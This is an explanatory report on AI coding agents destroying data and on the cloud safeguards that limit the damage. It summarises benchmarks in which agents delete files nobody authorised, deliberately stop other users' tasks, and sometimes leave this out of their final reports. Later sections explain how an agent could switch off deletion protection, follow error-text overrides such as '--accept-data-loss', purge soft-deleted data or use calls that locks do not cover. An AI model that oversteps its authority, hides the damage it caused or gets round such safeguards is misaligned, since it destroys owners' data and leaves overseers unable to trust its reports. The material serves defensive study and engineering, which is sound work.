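In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

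Agents did something the user had not authorised in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs. The product often mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source product that is more likely to ask before continuing.

The scenarios also include reading private credentials and weakening security settings, so these are not deletion rates either. In a repeat of the study, Claude Code and OpenHands made errors in 0% of runs in the scenarios labelled as data destruction, compared with 2.7% for Codex CLI and 12.8% for Google's Gemini CLI. Error rates were higher in scenarios about cleaning up files, ranging from 8.0% to 36.0%. The automatic scoring may also be too strict. People who reviewed a sample of 50 runs agreed with only 19 of the 25 errors it had flagged.

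The rates were much higher when something blocked the agent's task. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 268 cases in which an agent needs a resource that another task is already using. For example, a user asks the agent to start training a model, but another program is using the graphics processor. The agents could inspect the other task, had the system permissions to stop it, and could run commands without approval.

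The study covered 17 models in three products. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task but the other task failed. This rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code.

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those runs they deliberately interfered with the other task. In 31.9% of the examined cases where they interfered and the other task failed, their final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference. An owner who relies on the agent's report might therefore learn of the damage late or not at all.

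Stopping a program is often easier to reverse than deleting a database. But the same behaviour can destroy data, for example if an agent deletes another task's files to free disk space or overwrites a location the other task is using.

### What reduced the errors

Written instructions helped, though not reliably. Qu and colleagues compared 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, removing that statement raised the error rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which varied several features at once. In that set, GLM-4.6's error rate differed by 2.6 percentage points between the most and least explicit prompts.

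When Xie and colleagues asked agents to avoid affecting existing work, the rate at which agents completed their task at another's expense fell from 44.5% to 38.2%. Telling agents they were allowed to stop other programs raised the rate by about six percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tested a more specific warning. They used the rebuilds that each model had failed most often, where the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. After each tool output, they added a note describing the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would drop the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models caused harm in at most 62% of sessions.

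Stating the consequence seems to be an important part of the warning. Harm was between 58% and 82% when the note gave only the fact without the consequence, between 83% and 98% when a note of the same length did not mention the hazard, and between 67% and 80% when the user's message repeated the existing rule. One limitation is that someone has to know about the hazard in advance to write the warning.

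Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some defences, they built a variant of the task designed to get around the defence. The table shows totals across all five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the variant built to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, including limits on credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
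| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The defences were tested on different sets of incidents, so the table is not a strict ranking. Confirmation still looks very effective if the person confirming is careful. The simulated user approved only actions requested in the task, but real users may be less attentive. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests are presumably harmless, but Anthropic treats the figure as a sign that people get tired of checking.

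Confirmation can also stop agents from finishing their work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, but the two sets of tasks differed.

The results do not show how well keeping production credentials away from the agent works on its own. Wang and colleagues recommend this and list it among the defences they tested, but the 4% in the table is an average over limits on credentials, lists of allowed commands, lists of forbidden commands and spending caps.

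### From test results to real use

The risk in real use depends on how often tasks contain a hazard and how often the agent causes harm when they do. These experiments measure the second rate but not the first. Suppose an agent causes harm in 25% of hazardous tasks. It would cause harm about once in 4,000 tasks if one task in 1,000 is hazardous, or about once in 80 if one in 20 is.

Each study deliberately focused on difficult cases. Wang and colleagues started from past incidents and selected them to cover many types, regardless of how common each type is. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless approach would trigger more errors than a cautious one. Xie and colleagues checked that the existing task blocked the new one, and they call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents occur. Three-quarters of the prompts in UnderSpecBench lack a fully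 specified target.

The tests also let agents act without asking a person, except where researchers were testing confirmation. This probably makes the rates higher than for a user who reviews each command, but many real products do not ask by default either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Either the application or the tool can ask the user to confirm an action, but each often relies on the other to do so.

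Yao and colleagues paired 25 open-source applications with a sample of tools that can do serious damage. In 60.7% of the pairings, the default settings did not require a person to approve the action. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. The calculation gives every application equal weight regardless of popularity, so it does not show what share of real tool calls go ahead without approval.

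The rates may also change with newer models, though not always for the better. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of their rebuilds. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models on the same rebuilds. In ClashBench, however, GLM-5.3 had a higher rate in Claude Code than the older GLM-4.7 (47.3% compared with 33.0%). This may be partly because an error counts only if the agent also completes its own task, which a more capable model is more likely to do. But GLM-5.3 also interfered on purpose slightly more often.

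### Tests of the providers' safeguards

A brief search of the research literature found no experiment that tests agents on the same tasks with and without a cloud provider's safeguard. The four studies show how often agents take a harmful action in a test environment, but not how often deletion protection would have blocked that action, whether soft delete would have let the owner reverse it in time, or whether a locked backup would have restored the data.

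Some of the work comes close to testing these safeguards. The cloud rebuilds in ROGUE-AI use imitation cloud tools, and the defences include limits on credentials, but the paper reports no results for deletion protection or recovery windows. The database experiment by Kaya and colleagues tested how models respond when their permissions are too narrow, which differs from a provider refusing to delete a protected resource.

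Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery directly, but on local files, a small database, the version-control program Git and unsaved browser drafts. Their results show why having a copy does not guarantee a clean recovery. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file and a person then changed it. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit brought back the original text but erased the person's work. A method that merged the changes kept both when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

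The same problem appeared in the database. After an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action and made the database look as it had before, but it also destroyed the new row.

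## How does deletion protection work, and can an agent switch it off?

An agent can switch off deletion protection if its credential permits the call that does so. Many credentials do, because ordinary administrator roles often include the right to remove protection. The agent then only has to make one extra call before deleting the resource. Protection reliably stops the agent only if that right is reserved for someone else.

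### From delete call to refusal

Deletion protection is usually a flag, an on-off setting that the provider stores with the resource. For AWS's hosted databases, AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* describes a process with these steps:

1. The owner turns the flag on.
2. Someone sends a call to delete the database.
3. AWS refuses because the flag is on, and the database keeps running.
4. Anyone who still wants to delete the database sends a different call, "modify-db-instance", to turn the flag off.
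5. The next delete call succeeds.

AWS enforces the flag in its web console, command-line tool and API, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). A program therefore can't avoid the check by bypassing the console, as it can with a warning dialog. But a program can turn the flag off as easily as a person can. This doesn't interrupt the database, so its users would notice nothing until the deletion.

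### Flags, locks and liens

AWS's virtual servers have a similar flag, but AWS's *Change instance termination protection* lists several ways a protected server can still be deleted. Someone logged in to the server can shut it down, which deletes it if the owner has set it to be deleted on shutdown. AWS can delete it during a scheduled event, and so can Auto Scaling, the service that adds and removes servers as demand changes.

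On CloudFormation, the flag is called termination protection and applies to a stack, which is a group of resources that AWS manages together. When it is on, AWS blocks deletion of the stack and any stacks nested inside it, as AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* explains.

In Azure, an administrator can lock one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, which is roughly equivalent to an AWS account. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* says that everything in a locked group or subscription inherits the lock, including resources added later. A "CanNotDelete" lock blocks deletion, and a "ReadOnly" lock also blocks changes.

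Google Cloud has a flag for individual servers and a "lien" for a whole project, the container in which a customer groups resources. According to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*, a lien can block only the deletion of the project, so it presumably would not stop an agent from deleting a single database inside the project.

Providers also differ in how they handle requests to delete several resources at once. If one resource in an Azure group has a delete lock, Azure deletes nothing in the group. AWS may carry out part of the request. Suppose an agent asks it to delete four servers, two in each of two availability zones (separate locations within a region), and one is protected. AWS keeps both servers in the protected server's zone and deletes the two in the other zone.

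### Terraform's prevent_destroy

Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting is narrower than a provider's deletion protection flag. When an engineer adds it to a resource's configuration, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource. Only Terraform enforces the setting, so it doesn't block delete calls from the web console, another tool or an agent's own script.

Even within Terraform, the setting does not prevent every deletion. If someone removes the resource's description from the files, the setting goes with it, according to the *lifecycle reference* from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform. Terraform then destroys the resource because it is in the state file but no longer described in the files. An agent that can edit the files could cause this by accident while tidying them up.

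In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources from any kind of destruction, and someone replied that only a policy outside Terraform could guarantee that protection.

But prevent_destroy has one advantage over a provider's flag. Terraform checks it while planning, before deleting anything, so one protected resource stops the whole "terraform destroy" command. This would probably have prevented the DataTalks.Club deletion. If Grigorev had set only AWS's flag on the database, Terraform might still have deleted the load balancers and the server cluster, which would have taken the site down but left the data intact.

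Terraform can also override a provider's flag. In *Disable_api_termination not honored on destroy of AWS EC2 instance*, Plemmons reported that AWS refused to delete a protected server from the console or the command line, but "terraform destroy" removed it in 51 seconds. Terraform presumably turned the flag off first. Someone replied that Terraform treated this flag as protection against deletion by other tools. The discussion is undated, so newer versions may behave differently.

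The behaviour also varies between resources. Plemmons found that Terraform could not delete a protected load balancer. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, reports in *Deletion protection in Grafana Cloud* (2025) that Terraform cannot delete a protected Grafana system until someone explicitly removes the protection. Engineers who rely on a flag should therefore test it on a disposable resource, using the same tools as their agents.

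### Who can remove the protection

Deleting a protected resource requires permission to remove its protection and permission to delete it. An agent whose credential includes both can switch the protection off and then delete the resource, which is why Grigorev values the protection mainly for the extra step it adds.

Microsoft gives a similar reason for locks in *Use resource locks to protect resources*. Even a resource's owner must remove the lock before deleting the resource, and this extra step guards against unintended actions. It may also help when an agent believes it is deleting a test copy, because a refusal is evidence that it has the wrong target, but the agent has to interpret the refusal that way.

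The extra call also leaves a record. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* describes a monitoring rule that raises an alert when someone turns off the flag on an AWS database. But the rule searches the logs at intervals, and an agent can send both calls within seconds, so the database would probably be gone before anyone read the alert.

To stop the agent, a company has to give the two rights to different identities. Some safeguards make this easier than others:

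| Safeguard | What the provider refuses | What a caller needs to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS database flag | Deleting the database | Permission to change the database's settings |
| AWS server flag | Deleting the server through the API | Permission to change the server's settings |
| CloudFormation termination protection | Deleting the stack | A separate permission to change termination protection |
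| Azure lock | Deleting the resource or, with a read-only lock, changing it | Permission to manage locks, which the Owner role includes |
| Google Cloud server flag | Deleting the server | Permission to create servers |
| Google Cloud project lien | Deleting the project | A separate permission to change liens, which the Owner role includes |

An agent that manages AWS databases may need to change their settings, for example to add storage. The same AWS call can turn off deletion protection, so a company that blocks the call also stops the agent from doing that work. Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion* says that permission to create servers is enough to turn off a server's deletion protection. Many agents that deploy software need that permission.

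Separating the rights is easier for CloudFormation stacks, Azure locks and Google Cloud liens, because each has its own permission for removing protection. For instance, a company can let an agent delete Azure resources without letting it delete locks.

In *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager*, a guide to protecting projects that hold backups, Google warns that someone with the Owner role can remove a lien and then delete the project. It advises companies to stop giving users the Owner role and to create a separate role that can only change liens. Nobody holds this role permanently. An engineer who needs it gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the role expires after a set time, such as an hour. The same arrangement would let an agent request the role while leaving the decision to a person.

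A company can also forbid only the most dangerous delete calls. For example, AWS offers Auto Scaling groups, which are sets of servers that it expands or shrinks automatically. Since January 2026, companies have been able to let an identity delete empty groups but not groups with servers still running, according to AWS's *EC2 Auto Scaling Introduces New Mechanisms for Group Deletion Protection* (2026).

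### Organisation-wide deny rules

A large company may have hundreds of accounts, each with its own roles, and one role with too many permissions can undo the separation. An organisation-wide deny rule, which AWS calls a service control policy, applies across accounts and overrides permissions that an administrator grants within an account. In *How to enforce Tag presence for AWS RDS*, a user of AWS's help forum quotes an error message showing that such a rule blocked even the root user, the most powerful identity in an account.

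A rule can exempt a named role, as in the sample policies that AWS publishes. This pseudocode applies the same idea to an online shop:

```
ALLOW shop-agent
    to create, update and delete stacks

DENY everyone except platform-admin
    to change termination protection on stacks
```

Suppose the shop has a protected stack called "shop-live" and an unprotected one called "shop-test". The agent is supposed to delete shop-test but confuses the two:

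1. The agent asks AWS to delete shop-live. AWS refuses because the stack is protected.
2. The agent asks AWS to turn the protection off. AWS refuses because the agent is not platform-admin.
3. The agent has to report the problem or ask for help. If it notices its mistake, it can delete shop-test without anyone's permission.

In this example, the agent would fail at the second step even without the deny rule, because its permissions don't include changing termination protection. The deny rule matters if someone later gives the agent a broader role, or if the agent finds another user's token, as the PocketOS agent did. The rule doesn't help if the agent finds platform-admin's credential or can edit the rule.

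AWS uses the same permission for turning protection on and off, so the rule also prevents the agent from turning it on for an existing stack.

AWS advises companies to plan for legitimate exceptions to such rules and to explain the rules to developers so they don't waste time working out why a call failed. An agent needs the same explanation, or it may treat the refusal as a fault to fix.

### When an error message suggests the workaround

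An agent uses error messages to decide what to do next, so the wording of a refusal can affect whether it stops. When someone tries to delete a protected AWS server, the error message ends with "Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute and try again." Classmethod's *How to handle situations when you can't delete unwanted EC2 instances* (2026) shows that AWS was still using this text in January 2026. The advice is useful to a person who chose the right server, but an agent that chose the wrong one could follow it to turn off the protection and delete that server.

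Prisma, the tool involved in the Supabase deletion, had the same problem. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source software, explains that some commands stopped with a warning if they would destroy data. When no person was there to answer, the error text named the option that would override the warning, such as "--accept-data-loss". Madden argues that agents follow the error text because they are trying to make the command succeed.

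According to Madden, an agent asked to change one field in a schema dropped 87 tables because the project's settings file contained the address of the production database and Prisma did not check whether the database was live.

Madden gives few other details and was promoting a new version of Prisma that removes these options. The explanation is plausible, but the case doesn't show that the wording caused the deletion, since the agent might have found the option in the documentation anyway. Agents also don't always look for a way around a refusal. The small models Kaya and colleagues tested rarely used the administrator's credential planted in their database. A better test would give agents the same refusal with and without the name of the override.

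Prisma later made version 6.15 refuse the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. Version 8 has no command to reset the database. Its option to accept data loss still exists but covers only the deletions listed in the current plan, whereas the old option accepted any data loss the command caused. These checks run inside Prisma, so they share the main weakness of prevent_destroy. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with production credentials from connecting to the database directly.

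Cloud providers could also change their refusal messages to state what the deletion would destroy and tell the caller to ask the resource's owner, without including the command that removes the protection. Wang and colleagues found that warnings that stated the consequence reduced harm more, although they tested warnings that appeared while the agent worked, not refusals.

### What deletion protection does not cover

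These flags, locks and liens apply only to management calls, so an agent can still drop the tables or delete the rows of a protected database. Microsoft states that callers can delete data from a server's databases even when the server has a read-only lock. A lock on a storage account likewise does not prevent data calls from emptying it.

It can be hard to tell which calls a lock covers. Azure has two calls that delete a file share, a folder that several computers can use. A lock blocks "File Shares - Delete" because it is a management call, but it doesn't block "Delete Share", which is a data call. If the first call fails, an agent could easily try the second, which looks like another way to do the same job. To prevent this, a company also has to restrict the agent's data permissions.

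Deletion protection may not extend to backups either. Google Cloud's Filestore service, which stores shared files, has a deletion protection flag. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* notes that the flag doesn't stop anyone from deleting backups or reverting the files to an earlier snapshot, which would discard newer work.

An agent can also delete a resource by changing the configuration around it. CloudFormation's termination protection blocks deletion of the whole stack, but if an update removes a nested stack, AWS deletes that nested stack. In the shop example, the agent could therefore delete the live database by updating shop-live with a description that leaves the database out. A separate flag on the database should prevent this. AWS also lists CloudFormation's deletion policies as a way to keep a resource or take a snapshot of it instead of simply deleting it.

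A configuration change can also cause data loss if it makes Terraform destroy a database and build a new one, which starts without the old data. Terraform's prevent_destroy setting blocks such a plan. The database's own deletion protection flag should also block the replacement, unless Terraform turns it off first.

Someone could also close the whole account. Azure's locks don't prevent a customer from cancelling a subscription, although Azure waits before permanently deleting the resources. On AWS, a deny rule can block account closure. AWS is releasing a new version of its service to a limited number of customers, and it includes such a rule, which a project's users cannot change.

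Locking everything would cause problems, because some routine work depends on deleting things. Microsoft warns that a delete lock can stop machine-learning clusters from removing idle servers, so the customer keeps paying for them. A lock on the resource group that Azure Backup creates can make backups fail, because the service keeps at most 18 restore points and the lock stops it from removing old ones. HashiCorp recommends using prevent_destroy sparingly because it makes some configuration changes impossible. Engineers who often have to remove protection may let a script or an agent do it automatically, and then a blocked deletion no longer prompts anyone to stop and check.

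## How does soft delete work, and how long does it leave to notice a mistake?

Deletion protection blocks a delete call, whereas soft delete lets the call succeed but leaves people time to undo the deletion, even if the agent had every permission needed for the deletion.

### From delete call to purge

Most versions of soft delete follow the same steps:

1. The delete call changes the resource's state. Applications can no longer use the resource, and ordinary lists leave it out.
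2. A timer starts.
3. While the timer runs, an undo call makes the resource active again.
4. If nobody sends that call in time, the provider purges the resource, which means it destroys the data permanently.

According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, a delete call changes a project's state from "ACTIVE" to "DELETE_REQUESTED". The project stays in that state for 30 days, and an "undelete" call during that time restores it.

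### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway introduced a delay for whole projects in March 2025, after customers kept asking its staff to restore projects they had deleted by mistake. Staff could do so only some of the time, according to Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025). The company later extended the delay to volumes. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how it works when someone deletes a volume from the dashboard:

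1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, that the user has completed it.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead in the volume's "deletedAt" field.
3. It emails the administrators about the scheduled deletion.
4. A background process waits until it receives a cancellation or the 48 hours run out.
5. If someone cancels, Railway clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
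6. Otherwise, Railway detaches the volume from its services, destroys the data on the disk and updates its own records.

The background process runs on Temporal, a system that saves a history of each step, so a crash or restart during the two days does not lose the timer. If the process fails, Railway's published code clears the deletion time and reports the error.

Another part of the code, however, deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay, or if the user or the change identifier is missing. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless the request explicitly specifies otherwise.

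Railway extended the delay to its API only after the PocketOS deletion (Railway, *Changelog #0288*), although it already knew the API lacked one. Eleven days before that deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

Customers can also misunderstand how to undo a deletion. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a Railway customer's attempt to recover a volume by attaching it to a service. The command-line tool reported success, but the files remained inaccessible. According to Railway's support bot, a soft-deleted volume is frozen and should be restored through the link emailed to administrators.

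Another customer, egartei5, apparently got a volume working again by reattaching it (*cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*). The database and website were online, but Railway was still due to delete the volume on 12 August 2026. An agent that repaired its own mistake this way could report that everything was working while the volume was still scheduled for deletion.

### Versioning and delete markers

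Versioning keeps the earlier versions of each file when someone changes or deletes it. When a program asks AWS's S3 storage to delete a file without specifying a version, S3 adds an empty placeholder, called a delete marker, as the newest version. Anyone who then requests the file gets a "not found" error, but S3 still has the older versions, as AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains.

Suppose an agent deletes a price list that has two earlier versions:

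```
prices.csv    version 3    delete marker (newest)
              version 2    Tuesday's prices
              version 1    Monday's prices
```

AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* says that a delete request that specifies a version is permanent, so deleting version 2 would permanently erase Tuesday's prices. Deleting version 3 instead would make those prices reappear.

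Unlike soft delete, versioning has no timer, so old versions remain until someone or an expiry rule deletes them. It also protects against overwriting, which soft delete may not cover. But it works on individual files, whereas soft-deleting a bucket, disk, backup vault or project takes the whole resource out of use.

On S3, undoing a deletion by removing the delete marker requires permission to delete versions, according to AWS. The same permission allows someone to destroy the older versions. A company can let an agent make ordinary deletions but reserve this permission for a person. The agent then can't make its mistakes permanent by deleting versions, but it can't undo them either.

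S3 can also require a one-time code from a separate device to delete a specific version. According to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*, ordinary deletions still succeed without the code because they only add a marker.

Version history doesn't always protect against deletion, because some systems delete an item's history along with the item. S3's delete markers avoid this. Google's engineers found revision history useful for recovering from some kinds of data corruption, but not from most accidental deletions.

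Azure's object storage can combine soft delete with versioning. With soft delete alone, overwriting a file usually creates a hidden copy that expires at the end of the recovery window. If versioning is also on, the previous version stays until someone deletes it, and soft delete then keeps it for the recovery window. Microsoft recommends turning on both, along with a separate soft delete setting for containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets.

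### Current recovery windows

AWS's Recycle Bin can keep deleted disks, snapshots and machine images (templates for new servers). The customer must first create a retention rule specifying which resources to keep and for how long, according to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* The other services in the table have soft delete on by default, at least in some cases.

| Service | Recovery window | On by default? |
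|---|---|---|
| Railway volumes and projects | 48 hours | Yes |
| AWS Recycle Bin, disks | 1 to 7 days | No |
| AWS Recycle Bin, snapshots and machine images | 1 to 365 days | No |
| Microsoft Azure Backup | 14 days, extendable to 180 | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure object storage, files | 1 to 365 days | Depends on how the customer creates the storage account |
| Microsoft Azure Key Vault | 90 days, or as few as 7 if set at creation | Yes |
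| Google Cloud object storage | 7 days, extendable to 90 | Yes |
| Google Cloud projects | 30 days, but some contents may disappear sooner | Yes |

Key Vault stores passwords, encryption keys and certificates. Its default retention period is long because Microsoft wants users to have enough time to notice a missing secret.

According to Microsoft, soft delete for files on Azure is on by default when someone creates a storage account in the web portal, but off when they create it with PowerShell, a command-line tool. Agents tend to use the command line, so they may create storage without this protection even though the company's engineers are used to having it.

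Google's handbook lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays. In Google's experience, people report or detect most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days. Of the services in the table, only Key Vault has a longer default. But Google's figure covers gradual data corruption and hijacked accounts as well as sudden deletions. The owner of a busy website would probably notice a missing database much sooner.

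### Time to notice and time to act

Recovery through soft delete depends on one condition:

**time to notice + time to act < recovery window**

Suppose an agent deletes a database's disk at 18:00 on Friday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour soft-delete window would have closed 15 hours earlier, at 18:00 on Sunday. A 7-day window would leave another 105 hours to restore the disk, and a 14-day window would leave 273.

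If the team never checks its systems at weekends, a 48-hour window can't protect against deletions between 18:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Saturday. Deletions soon after that leave little time on Monday morning, when the team may need to find the right resource, contact someone with permission to restore it and work out the procedure.

Providers may not make exceptions for people who narrowly miss the recovery deadline. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho asked Railway about two volumes the day after their deletion date and was told that the deadline was a "hard cutoff" and the data was gone for good.

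A notification can help people notice a mistake sooner. In the Friday example, an administrator who reads Railway's email on Saturday can still cancel the deletion. Google Cloud emails both the user who deleted a project and the account's technical contacts. If an agent uses its own identity, the email to that identity may not reach a person, so the email to the technical contacts matters more.

AWS sends a "deleteVolume" event when a disk is permanently deleted from the Recycle Bin, but not when the disk enters it, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. A team that relies on this event for its alarm would learn of the mistake only after it could no longer recover the disk.

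How quickly someone notices a deletion also depends on how often people use the resource. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion within minutes because customers depended on the database. Arine describes in *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project* deleting a Google Cloud project that seemed unused and discovering two weeks later that it held pictures still in use. Arine restored the project within its 30-day recovery window, but the storage bucket did not come back. This fits Google Cloud's warning that it may delete a project's stored files after 7 days.

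An agent looking for unused resources may delete one that nobody has touched for weeks but that someone needs for a quarterly report. The mistake could then go unnoticed for up to three months. The agent's own report may not reveal the problem either, as Xie and colleagues found in their tests.

### Ways to lose the recovery window

An agent can destroy data despite soft delete if it can purge the data, change the settings or use a call that the feature doesn't cover.

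#### Purge commands

On Key Vault, a second command can purge, or permanently delete, a deleted vault or secret before the retention period ends. Purging requires a separate permission, so a company can let an agent delete secrets without letting it purge them. But Microsoft says the owner of an Azure subscription can generally purge a vault, so an agent with an owner's credential could delete a vault and then purge it.

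Purge protection, which is off by default, closes this gap. Once it is on, nobody can turn it off or purge the vault early. This includes Microsoft, according to its *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*.

According to HashiCorp's developer documentation, Terraform's Azure plug-in purges key vaults by default when it destroys them. Someone who runs "terraform destroy" may therefore lose the recovery window without asking for a purge, if the credential allows purging and purge protection is off.

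Railway lets users "force delete" a project during its 48-hour window. Google Cloud's object storage lets users only list or restore soft-deleted files, and AWS does not let anyone manually delete a resource from the Recycle Bin. An agent therefore can't permanently delete those files or resources early to finish a cleanup, although the customer may have to pay for the storage until the window closes.

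#### Shorter retention and expiry rules

Google Cloud and Microsoft both apply a new retention period only to files deleted after the change, so an agent can't shorten the recovery window for a file it has already deleted. But it could turn off soft delete before deleting the file. According to Google Cloud, doing this on its service requires only the general permission to update a bucket's settings.

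AWS has a stronger control for its Recycle Bin, which lets a customer lock a retention rule so that even an administrator can't change it immediately. Anyone who wants to change the rule must first unlock it and then wait 7 to 30 days, a delay the customer chooses (AWS, 2022). This gives the customer time to notice the unlocking and lock the rule again.

Expiry rules, which customers use to reduce storage costs, can delete data without any further call from the agent. On S3, a rule can permanently remove old versions after a set time. If a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill, the agent might add such a rule and destroy the versions the company would need to recover from a mistake. AWS recommends restricting who can create these rules as well as who can delete files.

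Google Cloud handles expiry more cautiously. A file deleted by an expiry rule enters soft delete like any other deleted file, and expiry rules can't remove files that are already soft-deleted.

#### Overwrites and missing versions

If an S3 bucket has never had versioning on, deleting or overwriting a file destroys the old contents. If versioning is suspended, versions saved before the suspension remain, but an ordinary delete request permanently removes a file that S3 stored without a version ID, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*.

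Soft delete in Azure Blob Storage covers many overwrites, but Microsoft lists exceptions. Soft delete does not preserve the old contents when someone overwrites a file in the archive tier, a cheaper form of storage for rarely used data. It also can't undo the individual writes that a virtual machine makes to a disk kept in Blob Storage. If an agent corrupts a database on such a disk, soft delete has no earlier state to restore.

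#### Calls outside the feature

Deleting a resource can bypass the protection on its contents. Azure's soft delete for files doesn't cover deletion of the container that holds them, which needs a separate setting. Neither setting covers deletion of the whole storage account. The locks described in the previous section can block deletion of the account, and liens can block deletion of Google Cloud projects.

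Similar actions can have different protections. According to a Railway reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), deleting a volume allows 48 hours to recover it, but wiping it does not. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, ebuka101 contacted Railway 24 hours after an engineer deleted a live environment and was told that the 48-hour window did not apply to environments.

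Microsoft now enforces soft delete for Azure Backup, but it says that in regions where this is still a preview, a caller using an older API version can turn it off and delete backups immediately. An agent that copies commands from an old script could use one of these versions without knowing the difference. Someone can also directly delete some of Azure Backup's disk and virtual machine snapshots before the soft-delete period ends.

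### What an undo may leave out

Undoing a deletion restores the resource, but not always its permissions and links. These are often separate records that refer to the resource, and the provider may delete them at the start of the recovery window and not restore them later.

When someone deletes a key vault, Azure also deletes the role assignments that give people and programs access to it, and the event subscriptions that notify other systems about changes. Restoring the vault brings back its secrets, but Microsoft says the owner must recreate the role assignments and subscriptions. Until then, an application may still fail even though its password is back in the vault.

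Missing permissions can block recovery. On Google Cloud, soft delete can't restore the access rules on a managed folder, which is a folder with its own permissions. If those rules gave someone access to a deleted file, an administrator may have to recreate them before that person can restore it.

Restoring a Google Cloud project may not end an outage quickly. The restored project has no billing account until someone links one again. Some services may need a manual restart, and it can take up to 36 hours for everything to work. The login connections that applications use may take one to three days.

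Other resources take more than one step to restore. Restoring a bucket with Google Cloud's command-line tool doesn't bring back its live files, which need a separate restore. An agent that checks only the bucket could wrongly conclude that the files are lost. On AWS, the owner must restore a machine image's snapshots before the image itself. If the snapshots have a shorter retention period and expire first, nobody can recover the image.

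Restoring deleted backups may also leave new data unprotected. When someone restores a deleted item in Azure Backup, its old backups become available again, but scheduled backups remain stopped until someone resumes them. Until then, another mistake could destroy all the data added since the last backup.

Reusing a deleted resource's name can also block its recovery. Azure keeps a deleted key vault's address record and prevents anyone from reusing its name during the recovery window. A new storage container can take a deleted container's name, but Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers* warns that the owner then can't restore the deleted one. If an agent deletes a container by mistake and creates an empty one with the same name to get an application running, it could block recovery of the original files.

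## How do object lock and immutable backups work?

Soft delete protects data only until the recovery window closes. Backups can last longer, but an agent can delete an ordinary backup too, and a provider may automatically delete some backups along with the original. Object lock and immutable backups prevent such deletions until a set date.

### Backups that disappear with the database

On AWS, a hosted database can have automated backups, which AWS makes on a schedule, and manual snapshots, which someone requests. According to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference page for the API call that deletes a database, AWS removes the automated backups immediately after the deletion unless the caller chooses to keep them. This default probably explains why the DataTalks.Club snapshots vanished from Grigorev's console.

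The caller can also have AWS take a final snapshot just before the deletion.

| Copy | After someone deletes the database | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated backups, by default | Gone | – |
| Automated backups, if the caller keeps them | Available | Until their retention period ends |
| Final snapshot, unless the caller skips it | Available | Until someone deletes it |
| Manual snapshots | Available | Until someone deletes them |

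AWS also keeps any automated backups that it has replicated to another region, whatever the caller chose.

By default, AWS takes a final snapshot before it deletes a database, but the caller has to name the snapshot. A delete call that neither names nor skips the snapshot should therefore fail, and an agent can fix the error by doing either. AWS's sample request skips the snapshot and omits the option to keep automated backups, so an agent that copied it would leave only manual snapshots and copies in other regions, if there were any. In AWS's sample response, the automated backups could have restored the database to a point less than five minutes before the request.

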